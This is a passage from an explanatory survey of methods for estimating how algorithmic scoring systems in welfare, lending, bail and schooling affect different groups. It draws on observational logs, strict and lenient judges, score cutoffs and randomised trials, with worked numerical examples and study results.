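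The method estimates the distribution of welfare under each rule, but not the number of people who gained or lost. If 100 people without recent work get training and 10 more of them find jobs than would have without it, training may have helped 10 and harmed none, or helped 30 and harmed 20.

### Why automated rules are hard to evaluate

A fully automated system meets the unconfoundedness condition by design if the log contains all of its inputs, because nothing else can influence its decisions.

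But the formula also requires *overlap*, meaning that some people with any given set of features must get each decision. Kasy notes in a footnote that deterministic algorithms fail this condition. If a lender approves everyone with a score of 600 or more and refuses everyone else, no approved applicant has the same score as a refused applicant, so the two groups can't be compared at any score.

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026), which develops methods for comparing rules while data are still arriving, allows the rule under evaluation to be deterministic. However, the rule that produced the data must have had some chance of taking every decision that the new rule would take. An evaluator can therefore assess a strict cutoff using records from caseworkers whose choices vary.

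Overlap can also be too small to give a reliable estimate. If only 2 of the 600 people without recent work had been trained, the estimate for all 600 would depend on those two, and would change by 50 percentage points if one of them found a job. A common remedy is to exclude the kinds of people who nearly always get the same decision, but *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating new rules from old logs, points out that this changes the population the estimate describes. In a study of justice, the people excluded could well be those the system almost never helps.

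Another remedy is to replace the single estimate with bounds. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) assumes that outcomes change only gradually with the features. Suppose 70% of borrowers with a score of 600 repay, and the repayment rate changes by at most half a percentage point for each point of score. Then between 60% and 80% of applicants with a score of 580 would repay, but at a score of 500 the range is 20% to 100%. The paper tested its bounds on randomised data from Yahoo, where the right answer was known. Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions overestimated the value of rules with lower thresholds, and the bounds corrected this. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) takes a similar approach to a deterministic pretrial risk score and looks for the rule that does best in the worst case the bounds allow.

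When officials see a score but make the decision themselves, overlap is usually much better, because two caseworkers may treat the same kind of person differently. But caseworkers may act on reasons that aren't in the records. A caseworker who meets two jobseekers with identical files may send the more motivated one to training, who would have had better prospects even without it. Zezulka and Genin cite *"We Would Never Write That Down"* (Petersen and colleagues, 2021), which describes a case where the records were inadequate.

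### Learning the effect of the prediction itself

A score can also affect people in ways that a yes-or-no decision doesn't capture, for instance by changing the interest rate on a loan. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when ordinary records can show what would have happened to a person with given features if their prediction had been different. It proves that the records can't show this without further assumptions if the prediction is a fixed function of those features.

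For example, let x be a jobseeker's past months out of work and p the predicted number of future months. Suppose the actual number is a × x + b × p, where b is the effect of the prediction. If the model always predicts p = 0.5x, the actual number is (a + 0.5b) × x, so we can estimate only the sum a + 0.5b from the records. If that sum is 1, the prediction may have no effect (a = 1, b = 0) or account for half of the future months out of work (a = 0.5, b = 1).

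The paper identifies three ways out:

- Some randomness in the predictions gives people with the same features different scores.
- The model may be more complex than the direct link between features and outcomes. If it predicts p = 0.5x + 0.1x², the outcome includes the term 0.1b × x², and the amount of curvature reveals b. This works only if the direct effect of x really is a straight line.
- The prediction may take only a few values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". If outcomes otherwise change smoothly with the features, a sudden jump where the label changes must come from the label.

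The last two methods assume that the prediction has the same effect whatever a person's features. This is awkward in a study of inequality because it rules out differences in effect between groups. An evaluator could fit a separate model for each group, but would still be assuming that everyone within a group responds alike.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on US census data with simulated effects of prediction. They trained a second model to forecast outcomes from the features and the original prediction. When none of the three conditions held, the second model's forecasts for a new scoring model were worse than those of a model that left the prediction out. When any one of them held, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of a model trained on data from the new scoring model. The simulated effects had the form that the theory assumes, so the test doesn't show how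 often real effects do. The later review *Performative Prediction* (2023) still describes identification as an important obstacle in practice.

The paper's advice seems sound in any case. It recommends that organisations record each prediction alongside the outcome, which few public datasets do, and change their models gradually, because estimates become less reliable the more a new model differs from the old one.

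### Allowing for reasons that nobody recorded

If officials may have had unrecorded reasons, an evaluator can ask how much those reasons would have to matter to change the conclusion. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) does this by limiting how far unselected people can differ from selected people with the same features.

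Suppose a third of applicants of a certain kind get loans, and 2% of those borrowers default. If refused applicants of the same kind would be one to two times as likely to default, their default rate would be between 2% and 4%, and the rate for all such applicants would be between 2% and 3.3%. A limit of 1 instead of 2 on this ratio would mean there were no unrecorded reasons, and with no limit the bounds would be as wide as those from the log alone.

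The same method gives bounds on the welfare a decision rule produces, using weights for the four combinations of decision and outcome like those used earlier to score loan decisions. Welfare is lowest when the people the rule approves default, and the people it refuses would have repaid, as often as the limit allows. The method still requires overlap, so it doesn't help when decisions follow a strict cutoff.

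Rambachan and colleagues used the method on 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. Some unrecorded reasons were the applicants' own. An applicant might turn down an offer because another bank had made a better one.

The researchers built a credit score from these data and estimated its average squared error. Assuming that no unrecorded reasons affected the loan decisions, they found that the error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those with above-median incomes. The bounds on the error for the two groups began to overlap only when the analysis allowed applicants without loans to be 1.69 times as likely to default as borrowers with the same features. The score's AUC was nearly the same for both groups under the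 original assumption (0.616 for the lower-income group and 0.603 for the higher-income group).

Unrecorded reasons could also affect who gets credit. Suppose the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants. Switching from the ordinary score to one that allowed for a doubled risk among people without loans would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

### A forecast for unemployed people in Switzerland

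The most detailed use of this kind of adjustment to study inequality between groups is Zezulka and Genin's 2024 study of Swiss jobseekers. They wanted to know how using a risk score to allocate training would change long-term unemployment among women and men. Their method rests on five assumptions:

- *Consistency*: a person's recorded outcome is their potential outcome under the decision they actually got.
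- *Unconfoundedness*: the recorded features include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, before and after deployment.
- *No unprecedented decisions*: the new policy doesn't send any kind of person to a programme that such people never entered before. This is the part of overlap that the forecast needs.
- *Stable effects*: each programme works as well as before for people with the same features.
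- *No feedback*: the mix of people who become unemployed stays the same.

Zezulka and Genin concede that the last assumption is strictly false, because some of the people the service helps will later lose their jobs again. They expect this to matter little because the unemployed are few compared with the employed. The assumption of stable effects would fail if a programme only helped its participants get jobs ahead of other people.

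Let A be a person's group. Given the five assumptions, the theorem is

P_after(Y | A) = Σ P_before(Y | A, X, D) · P_before(X | A) · P_after(D | A, X)

where the sum runs over all combinations of features and decisions that can occur under the new policy. It is Kasy's formula applied to one group, with room for more than two decisions. The first two factors come from existing records. The last describes how the new policy would allocate people, which the researchers have to model because nobody has used it yet.

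In the proof, unconfoundedness means that the outcomes of people who got a decision are representative of everyone with the same features. Stable effects mean that those outcomes also apply under the new policy, and the absence of feedback means that the mix of people stays the same.

The data cover 64,296 people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. The researchers tested the policies on half of them, 32,148 people. They counted a person as long-term unemployed if that person stayed out of work for 12 months after a programme began, or after an estimated starting date if the person had no programme. Caseworkers chose the programmes at their discretion. The unusually detailed records include information about the caseworker and the caseworker's own assessment of each client's prospects, which makes unconfoundedness more believable than with an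 ordinary log.

To estimate each programme's effect, the researchers predicted everyone's outcome in every programme. For people who had taken the programme, they added a correction:

(actual outcome − predicted outcome) / (chance that such a person would enter the programme)

The average comes out right if either the predicted outcomes or the estimated chances are right, so the method is called doubly robust.

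| Programme | Participants | Average effect on the risk of long-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Computer course | 905 | −11.4 points |
| Vocational training | 858 | −11.1 points |
| Language course | 1,504 | −5.3 points |
| Personality training | 1,177 | −1.8 points |
| Employment programme | 611 | +1.8 points |
| Job search programme | 11,610 | +3.4 points |

These effects are relative to no programme, which is what 47,631 people got. The service had sent most participants to job search courses, which seem to have made outcomes slightly worse. The two best programmes had fewer than 1,000 participants each. The paper's confidence intervals are about a hundredth of a point wide, which is too narrow to reflect the full uncertainty. With 858 people in vocational training, the margin of error on their unemployment rate alone is about 3 points. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not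 account for uncertainty in the individual effects.

They then simulated two policies. The Belgian-style rule, modelled on Flanders, gives priority to those with the highest predicted risk. The Austrian-style rule gives priority to people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk, and puts everyone else at the end of the queue in random order. They ran each policy with three versions of the risk score: one with no fairness constraint, one pushed towards statistical parity between women and men, and one pushed towards equality of opportunity. The table shows long-term unemployment when each person in the queue gets the most effective programme that still has room.

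| Policy and constraint on the score | Women | Men | Gap | Gap with five times as many places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 | |
| Belgian-style, none | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Belgian-style, statistical parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Belgian-style, equality of opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Austrian-style, none | 40.5% | 37.1% | 3.4 | 1.2 |
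| Austrian-style, statistical parity | 40.8% | 36.9% | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Austrian-style, equality of opportunity | 40.8% | 36.9% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

(Gaps are in percentage points, and rounding makes some differ slightly from the difference between the two rates.)

The fairness-constrained scores left larger gaps than the unconstrained score under both policies. Women's actual risk was higher, so the unconstrained score gave more of them priority. The constraints brought women's scores closer to men's, which underestimated women's risk and gave more of the good places to men. With the equality of opportunity constraint and the existing number of places, the Belgian-style rule left a slightly larger gap than the caseworkers had.

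With the existing places, the overall rate of long-term unemployment fell from 41.4% to 38.6% under all six combinations in the table. This hardly supports the abstract's other claim, that the constraints undermined efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall. The constraints instead changed who benefited. Since women were the worse-off group, equality, maximin and priority would all favour the unconstrained score.

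The Austrian-style rule, which the Austrian service's advocates defend as cost-effective, did no better overall than the Belgian-style one. This fits older evidence that risk is a poor guide to who benefits from help. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a model by Black and colleagues (2003) that predicted the length of unemployment better than earlier models in other US states, but whose predictions were generally unrelated to how much people gained from services. Giving priority to high-risk people can still be justified as help for the worst-off. In the Swiss simulation, matching people to programmes mattered more than which of the two queues was used. When people in the Belgian-style queue got a random available programme instead of the best one, overall long-term unemployment was 40.0%.

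These results are forecasts from data gathered before deployment. No Swiss agency used these policies, and the simulated rules are simplified versions of those in Belgium and Austria. The gains from matching are probably too optimistic, because the same estimates were used both to choose each person's programme and to score the result. A programme that looked good for someone by chance would have been chosen and then counted as a success. The results for a fivefold increase in places also assume that the programmes would work equally well at that size.

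### Using the formula after deployment

Zezulka and Genin use their theorem only to look ahead, but one can also run it backwards. Once a system is in use, the group's actual outcomes are on record, and the missing quantity is what the old procedure would have produced. Under the same kind of assumptions, this is

P_old(Y | A) = Σ P_after(Y | A, X, D) · P_after(X | A) · P_old(D | A, X)

The first two factors now come from records made after deployment. The last factor, the share of people with each set of features who used to get each decision, comes from the old files. Subtracting the result from the group's actual outcome gives the effect of deployment on the group.

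Suppose the jobseekers in the first table are one group under a new scoring system, and 53% of them are in work. The old files show that caseworkers used to train 10% of people with recent work and 25% of those without. Under the old procedure, the share in work would have been

0.4 × (0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 72%) + 0.6 × (0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 40%) = 54.2%

The system has therefore reduced employment by 1.2 points, even though it trains 200 people and caseworkers would have trained only 190. Repeating the calculation for another group would show whether the system had widened or narrowed the employment gap between the two groups.

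Unlike a before-and-after comparison, this method uses outcomes from a single period, so the evaluator doesn't mistake a recession for an effect of the system. The evaluator also doesn't have to guess how caseworkers will respond to the score. But the calculation assumes that without the system, the service would still decide cases as it did in the old files.

Several of the other assumptions are easier to check at this stage. The evaluator can look for feedback by comparing the mix of jobseekers before and after deployment, although a change could have other causes. To check overlap, the evaluator can count whether the new system trains some people of every kind that the old procedure sometimes trained. A fully automated system will often fail this check. The evaluator would then have to use outcomes from before deployment and assume that training still works as well as it did.

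Unconfoundedness and stable effects together imply that people with the same features and the same decision fare equally well before and after. If 50% of trained people without recent work now find jobs, but only 45% did when caseworkers trained more of them, training may have improved, or the service may now be picking the most promising people for reasons it doesn't record. The data alone can't determine which explanation is right. Equal rates wouldn't prove that the records are complete either, because the same unrecorded reasons could have influenced decisions in both periods.

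The evaluator can still work out how strong such reasons would have to be. In the example, 100 people without recent work missed out on training that the old procedure would have given them. The estimate assumes that 50% of them would have found work with training. If the other figures stay the same, the true rate would have to be about 38% for the loss of 1.2 points to disappear. Because 40% of untrained people with the same record found work, this would mean that training would have slightly reduced these 100 people's chances of finding work.

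## Natural experiments: differing decision-makers and score cutoffs

Adjusting for recorded features can mislead when officials act on reasons they don't write down, and it can't work when a system treats everyone with the same features alike, because there are no differently treated people to compare. Systems already in use sometimes contain accidental variation that avoids these problems. A court's rota may send one defendant to a strict judge and a similar defendant to a lenient one. Two applicants whose scores differ by a single point may get different decisions because they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Researchers call these natural experiments because chance affects which decision people get, roughly as a coin toss would in a planned experiment.

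### Strict and lenient judges

In New York City, a judge sets the terms on which a defendant can go free before trial, at a hearing that usually lasts a few minutes. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) examines 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, in which 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants went free. Judges are supposed to release most people while limiting misconduct, which the paper defines as missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. Part of the gap could be legitimate, because the risk of misconduct might differ between the groups. The paper therefore tests whether judges release white and Black defendants at the same rate when the defendants have equal *misconduct potential*, meaning that they would act the same way if released.

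Because of selective labels, researchers can't match people on misconduct potential directly. Matching them on criminal history and current charge reduces the gap from 6.8 points to 5.2 (both figures compare cases from the same court and period), but this can hide some of the disparity researchers are trying to measure. If police have been quicker to arrest Black people, longer records are one reason defendants with equal misconduct potential get different decisions.

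Arnold and colleagues instead rely on the rota that assigns judges to court shifts. Hardly anyone can predict which judge will hear a given case, so each of the 268 judges should see about the same mix of defendants as colleagues in the same court and period. To check this, the researchers tested whether defendants' recorded features predicted how lenient their judge was, and found no clear sign that they did (p = 0.30 for white defendants and 0.10 for Black defendants).

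The first of the method's two steps is to estimate what share of each group would commit misconduct if everyone were released. Suppose that 30% of those released commit misconduct when judges release 70% of a group, 32% when they release 80%, and 34% when they release 90%. No judge releases everyone, so the group's overall rate is not observed directly, but extending the trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 36%.

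The second step uses that estimate, μ, to work out how often each judge releases people of each kind:

release rate among those who would comply = (share of all defendants released who complied) / (1 − μ)

release rate among those who would commit misconduct = (share of all defendants released who committed misconduct) / μ

If 54% of a judge's white defendants are released and comply, and 35% of white defendants would not comply if released (μ), the judge releases 54/65 = 83% of the white defendants who would comply. Repeating this for Black defendants gives one racial gap in release rates among people who would comply and another among people who would not. The overall measure is the average of the two gaps, weighted by the shares of all defendants who would and would not comply.

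By the most cautious estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points remained between defendants with equal misconduct potential. The gap was larger among stricter judges.

### Four quantities for assessing an algorithm

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied the same idea to an algorithm that recommends which defendants to release. They built the algorithm from the New York records, and the courts never used it. It predicts misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, without using race, and recommends releasing the 73% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, the same share that was actually released.

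For each race, the calculation needs μ, as before, and ρ, the share of defendants whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. Researchers can calculate ρ for a judge's own decisions directly from the records, but not for the algorithm's, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judges detained. They therefore estimate the algorithm's ρ as they did μ, by extrapolating towards a judge who releases everyone.

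| | White | Black | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% | −9.0 |
| Algorithm would release, and would commit misconduct (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% | 1.3 |
| Algorithm would release | 78.4% | 68.0% | 10.4 |
| Release rate among those who would comply | 85.3% | 82.8% | 2.5 |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 65.3% | 48.9% | 16.5 |

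The paper gives μ, ρ and the 10.4-point gap, and the other figures follow from these and the overall release rate, apart from small rounding errors. For white defendants, for example, 22.6/34.6 = 65.3% and (78.4 − 22.6)/(100 − 34.6) = 85.3%. About 39% of all defendants would commit misconduct, so the gap at equal potential is

0.61 × 2.5 + 0.39 × 16.5 = 8.0 points

The paper's own figure, calculated from unrounded data, is 7.9 points, or 76% of the 10.4-point gap. The summary of the 2020 working paper gives 8 points and 77%. A simpler model, based on a widely used pretrial tool, had a gap of 6.7 points.

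Most of the gap is among people who would commit misconduct. Among those who would comply, the gap is too small to distinguish from chance at this release rate. There is therefore little evidence of injustice if only people who would comply have a claim to release, but a good deal if everyone awaiting trial has one because no court has yet convicted them.

The algorithm's gap at equal potential is nearly twice the judges' 4.2 points, although both release the same share of defendants overall. If the courts had followed every recommendation, about 15 more of every 1,000 Black defendants would have been jailed before trial, and about 17 fewer of every 1,000 white defendants. This effect of deployment on release is hypothetical, since real judges can ignore a recommendation. It is also specific to this algorithm. A 2018 study by Kleinberg and others, which Arnold and colleagues follow in building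 theirs, found that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities compared with New York's judges.

### Beyond the most lenient judge

All these estimates depend on how often the people whom even lenient judges detain would commit misconduct if released. In the invented example, the most lenient judge released 90% of the group, and 34% of those released committed misconduct, which is 30.6% of the whole group. The remaining tenth could add anywhere from 0 to 10 percentage points, so from the records alone, μ could be anywhere between 30.6% and 40.6%. Extending the line to 36% assumes that 54% of the remaining tenth would commit misconduct. If every judge considers these people dangerous, the true figure might be 80%, which would make μ 38.6%.

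Some New York judges release 85% of defendants or more. With a judge at 85%, the bounds on μ for each race would be 15 points wide, while the estimated difference between the races is 9 points. The bounds would therefore not show which group has the higher risk, and the precise results come from the curve the researchers fit. They tried three kinds of curve, which gave estimates of 8.6, 8.0 and 7.9 points for the algorithm's gap. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but all three curves would fail to capture a sudden change among the people no judge releases.

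Selective labels made little difference here. Calculating the gap from released defendants alone, without extrapolation, lowers the estimate by only 1.2 points.

### Removing the gap

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, show how to remove such a gap from scores that add up points for each feature. For each feature k, let Γ be the average difference between Black and white defendants with equal misconduct potential, and let β be the feature's weight in the score. The gap in scores is then

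gap = Σ Γ(k) × β(k)

If Black defendants have 0.2 more past convictions than white defendants with equal potential, and each conviction adds 5 points to the score, convictions contribute 1 point to the gap. To remove the gap, one subtracts 0.2 convictions from every Black defendant's record, adjusts every other feature in the same way, and fits the score again. Γ is then zero for every feature, so the gap is zero too.

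In the 2024 draft of the same paper, a conventional score based on 12 features was 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with equal potential. The new score had no gap, and its average squared error was 12.1% lower. The gain in accuracy came from a separate correction, which fits the score to all defendants instead of only those whom judges released. That correction alone reduced the error by about 12.5%, so removing the gap made the score slightly less accurate, although the draft calls the result a rare "free lunch". Removing the gap this way may also be illegal in the United States, because it treats people differently according to race. And removing a gap in scores is only a first step towards changing what happens to defendants.

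### Using judges to measure welfare

The New York studies measure misconduct, which matters to the courts, but not defendants' welfare. A person in jail may lose a job or a home, and the release gap doesn't show how often that happens in either group. Arnold and colleagues also point out that misconduct potential may reflect discrimination elsewhere, such as heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods. A gap of zero would mean that the bail decision adds no inequality beyond what such discrimination has already caused.

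Researchers can use the same chance assignment to measure effects on welfare if they follow up everyone, including people in jail. Suppose that a lenient judge releases 80% of defendants and a strict judge 60%, and that a year later 46% of the lenient judge's defendants are in work, against 44% of the strict judge's. The 20-point difference in release has produced a 2-point difference in employment, so release raises the chance of being in work by 2/20, or 10 percentage points. Arnold and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang that used randomly assigned judges to estimate the effects of detention on employment.

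This is a decision effect, and evaluators can estimate it separately for each group. The estimate is valid only if judges affect employment solely through release and the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. Even then, it applies only to the fifth of defendants whose release depends on which judge they get. Detention may do more or less harm to the people both judges would detain, so if a risk score mainly changed decisions about those people, the estimate would be a poor guide to the score's deployment effect.

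A fully automated system has no strict and lenient officials, since one program decides every case. But such systems often have cutoffs.

### A dropout warning in Wisconsin

According to Liu and colleagues, Wisconsin gave its schools a score for every middle-school student from 2012 to 2023, predicting whether the student would graduate from high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 students with both a score and a known graduation outcome. The system labelled students as low, moderate or high risk, and the state advised schools to attend to the high-risk students first. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

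Comparing these rates can't show whether the label helped anyone, since it went to students who were already less likely to graduate. But the system used a strict cutoff, normally labeling students high risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. (Formally, it added a margin of about 3 points to the prediction and compared the result with 78.5%.) Students with predictions of 75% and 76% are nearly alike, so if those just below the cutoff graduate more often than those just above it, the label is the likely reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump between the lines at that point.

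The main analysis used 1,888 students within one percentage point of the cutoff, all in districts that logged on to the system. Students on either side of the cutoff had similar attendance and backgrounds, and there was no sign that anyone had manipulated scores to get a particular label.

| Students near the high-risk cutoff | Number | Effect of the label on graduation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
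| All | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Non-White | 1,086 | +1.8 | −7.0 to +10.7 |
| Eligible for free or cheaper school lunches | 1,476 | +2.8 | −5.0 to +10.6 |
| Girls | 782 | −0.1 | −10.0 to +10.0 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large for a label, but the data are also consistent with no effect or a small harmful one. Doubling the width of the window brings in more students, who are less alike, and lowers the estimate to 2.4 points.

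The estimates by group are even less certain. Perdomo and colleagues find no good evidence that the effect differs between White and non-White students, and the intervals are so wide that the label could have either widened or narrowed the racial gap in graduation among students near the cutoff. If the overall figure is roughly an average of the effects on the two groups, the effect on White students would be about 9 points, and the label would have widened the gap. That would matter a great deal, because in 2019–20, 94% of Wisconsin's White students graduated on time, compared with 75% of its Black students.

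They suggest the result may have been weak because schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into useful help. This is hard to check because nobody collected systematic data on how schools responded to the scores. Schools may have done nothing or tried things that didn't work.

Perdomo and colleagues also doubt that the individual scores were necessary. They built one model from all the data and another from only school and district data. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% of those picked by the full model graduated, compared with 68% of those picked by the simpler one. Both groups needed help, and an intervention that helped them equally would produce as many extra graduates whichever group it targeted. But the simpler model would miss struggling students in good schools. In the 2025 conference version, Perdomo and colleagues still question the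 value of individual predictions where inequality largely determines outcomes.

The 4.8 points may also overstate the overall gain. School counsellors have limited time, and time spent on students just below the cutoff may come from those just above it. If the label raised graduation by 2.4 points just below the cutoff and lowered it by 2.4 points just above, the estimated jump would be 4.8 points even though the number of graduates had not changed.

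### Automated loans in Kenya

The Wisconsin study measured graduation, which is one part of welfare. Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021), in *Fintech and household resilience to shocks*, measured a wider range of outcomes and surveyed both people an automated lender had accepted and people it had turned down. The lender, M-Shwari, offers small 30-day loans by mobile phone for a fee of 7.5%. It scores customers on their phone and mobile-money records when they open an account, and only those above a cutoff can borrow at first. Customers never learn their scores, so they can't easily manipulate them to get above the cutoff.

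The figures here come from the 2019 working paper. The researchers surveyed 4,136 people about a year and a half to two years after they had opened accounts in early 2015. All had scores within about ten points of the cutoff, a range that contained 15% of new accounts.

| Outcome | Just below the cutoff | Effect of qualifying |
|---|---|---|
| Has any loan | 46% | +10.6 points |
| Went without something after a setback, such as illness or job loss | 68% | −6.3 points |
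| Spent money on education | 77% | +5.8 points |
| Total consumption, savings and assets | | No clear effect |

Almost 90% of households had suffered a setback in the previous six months, so the second result applies to nearly all of them. The education result is only marginally significant. The loans averaged about $5, and the researchers did not expect them to transform anyone's finances. They found no difference in effects between men and women.

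An evaluator's conclusion depends on the choice of welfare measure. An evaluator who looks at average consumption would find no benefit from the lender's approvals, but one who uses a measure based on sufficiency, such as the share of households that have to go without something, would find a benefit.

These estimates measure the effect of qualifying at the outset, not of borrowing. Many who qualified never borrowed, and some who fell short qualified later by saving in their accounts. According to the lender's records, qualifying at the outset made people 24 percentage points more likely to have taken an M-Shwari loan. If qualifying helped only these extra borrowers, the loans made them about 26 points less likely to go without something (6.3 divided by 0.24). That seems a large effect for such small loans, even though people could borrow repeatedly. Some of the benefit may have come from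 larger or earlier loans to people who would have borrowed anyway, or the estimate may be too high by chance.

*Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2022) used a similar design in Malawi and also found mixed results. Access to digital loans did not harm people's financial well-being, but most borrowers repaid late and incurred high fees.

### From the cutoff to a whole group

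A cutoff study estimates an effect for people whose scores are close to the line. A justice metric for a group needs the effect on everyone in it. Compared with refusing everybody, a lender's average effect on group g is

Σ τ(g, x) × P(g, x), summed over all scores x at or above the cutoff

where τ(g, x) is the effect of a loan on members of the group with score x, and P(g, x) is the share of the group with that score. The lender's log contains P. A cutoff study supplies τ at one value of x.

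Suppose the lender in the running example uses a strict cutoff, and 100 approved applicants in each group score just above it. A cutoff study finds that a loan raises their income by €40 a month in both groups. Another 500 approved applicants in R and 200 in B score well above the cutoff, and the study can't show what they gain.

| Gain for approved applicants well above the cutoff | Average gain in R | Average gain in B | Change in the gap (R minus B) |
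|---|---|---|---|
| €0, because they could borrow elsewhere | €4 | €4 | €0 |
| €40, the same as at the cutoff | €24 | €12 | +€12 |
| €80, because they can use the money better | €44 | €20 | +€24 |

The averages are per applicant, including those refused. Equal effects at the cutoff don't imply equal effects on the groups. All three rows are consistent with the same finding at the cutoff, but the lender has no effect on the gap between the groups in the first row and widens it by €24 a month in the third.

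The study is much more useful for judging a small change in the rule. Suppose a slightly lower cutoff would bring in 20 more people from R and 40 more from B. If they also gain €40 a month each, the average rises by €0.80 in R and €1.60 in B, and the gap narrows by €0.80. The lender couldn't estimate this effect from a log alone, but the estimate becomes less reliable the further the lender moves the cutoff.

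The people near a cutoff may also differ between groups. In Wisconsin, among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating, White students had an average score of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A lower score meant higher predicted risk, so schools that worked down the list would reach the White students first, although both groups needed help equally. Non-White students at the cutoff were also at greater real risk than White students with the same score. The label's effects at the cutoff could therefore differ between the groups because their risks differ, so comparing those effects would not show how the label affects White and non-White students who are equally at risk.

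The people who matter most under some theories of justice may have scores far from the cutoff. The main Wisconsin estimate rests on fewer than 1% of the students in the data, while the system labelled about 11% of students high risk. A prioritarian would give the most weight to the students with the very lowest scores, and the label may have done far more for them than for students at the cutoff, or nothing at all.

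## Randomised trials

A randomised trial can include people at every score, not only those near a cutoff, because the researchers choose in advance what to randomise. That choice also determines which effect they measure.

| What chance determines | What the researchers compare | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | People who got a yes by chance and people who got a no | The average decision effect |
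| Whether the official sees the score | Cases with the score and cases without it | The deployment effect, if seeing some scores doesn't change how the official handles other cases |
| Which offices use the system | Offices with the system and offices without it | The deployment effect, including knock-on effects within each office's area |

If a trial selects at random which caseworkers see a score, the jobseekers in its two arms are alike on average, so the difference in their average welfare estimates the deployment effect. This estimate reflects how caseworkers use the score in practice, including whether they follow, ignore or misread it.

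Deployment effects are often much harder to detect than decision effects, because a score changes only some decisions. In the earlier training example, training was worth €300 a month to each person who got it, but using the score was worth €6 a month per jobseeker. If the standard deviation of monthly income is €600, a trial needs about 63 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the €300 effect, and about 157,000 in each arm for the same chance of detecting the €6 effect.

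When individual cases are randomised, a caseworker who has seen a hundred scores may start to judge cases without scores differently too, which would make the two arms look too similar. Randomising whole offices deals with this problem, but 20 offices with the system and 20 without will differ in many other ways, however many people each office serves.

Some trials randomise the decision only among people a model has already picked. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) reports a trial in which a model helped choose whom to offer mental health support. New jail bookings were an estimated 3.7 percentage points lower in the outreach group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). This design can show whether outreach helps people like these, but not whether the model chose them better than staff would have.

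### Lending to some refused applicants

The lender in the running example refused 700 applicants in group B and doesn't know how many would have repaid. Suppose it picks 5% of them at random, which is 35 people, and lends to them anyway. Of these, 14 repay and 21 default. The estimated repayment rate among all 700 is therefore 40%, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 56%:

0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 35)

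If p is the true rate, the share of B's would-be repayers whom the lender's rule approves is

240 / (240 + 700p)

This figure is 46% if p is 0.40, and 38% and 59% at the two ends of the interval for p. Based on the log alone, it could have been anywhere from 25.5% to 100%. Four times as many random approvals would roughly halve the width of the interval for p.

To compare the groups, the lender has to do the same in group R, where 5% of the refused applicants is 20 people. If 8 of them repay, the rule approves between 66% and 87% of R's would-be repayers. That whole range is above the range for B, so the lender can conclude that its rule misses a larger share of the creditworthy applicants in B. The comparison took 55 loans, and the lender could not have made it from ordinary records, however many it had.

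Repayment data don't show whether borrowing made anyone better off. If a repaid loan is worth 1, a default −1 and any refusal 0, the 35 people in B lost 7 units in total. If refusing someone who would have repaid is instead worth −1, the 14 who repaid gained 2 units each and the group gained 7 overall. To replace these assumed weights with evidence, the lender would have to ask the 35 borrowers and some of the other 665 applicants how they were doing. Detecting a modest change in income would require far more than 35 borrowers.

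### Digital loans in Nigeria

Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022) report a much larger trial of this kind in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*. They worked with a Nigerian lender whose app scores applicants on data from their smartphones. Its loans usually last 28 days and cost 15% to 22% a month in interest. Between August 2019 and February 2020, 46,937 new applicants entered the trial. The lender approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless the application looked fraudulent, and applied its usual cutoff to the other half. About three months later, the researchers interviewed 1,618 applicants by phone.

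Automatic approval raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because people reported less depression. The researchers could rule out large effects, good or bad, on income and spending, resilience to setbacks, and women's economic empowerment. Offering a larger first loan had no clear effect on any of these outcomes. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), describes the gain in well-being as one for people the lender would otherwise have refused.

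For those people, the trial estimates the decision effect of an approval. It also estimates a deployment effect, because half the applicants faced the lender's ordinary scoring rule. The rule lowered the well-being of the people it excluded, compared with approving everyone. An evaluator who measured only income would have missed this.
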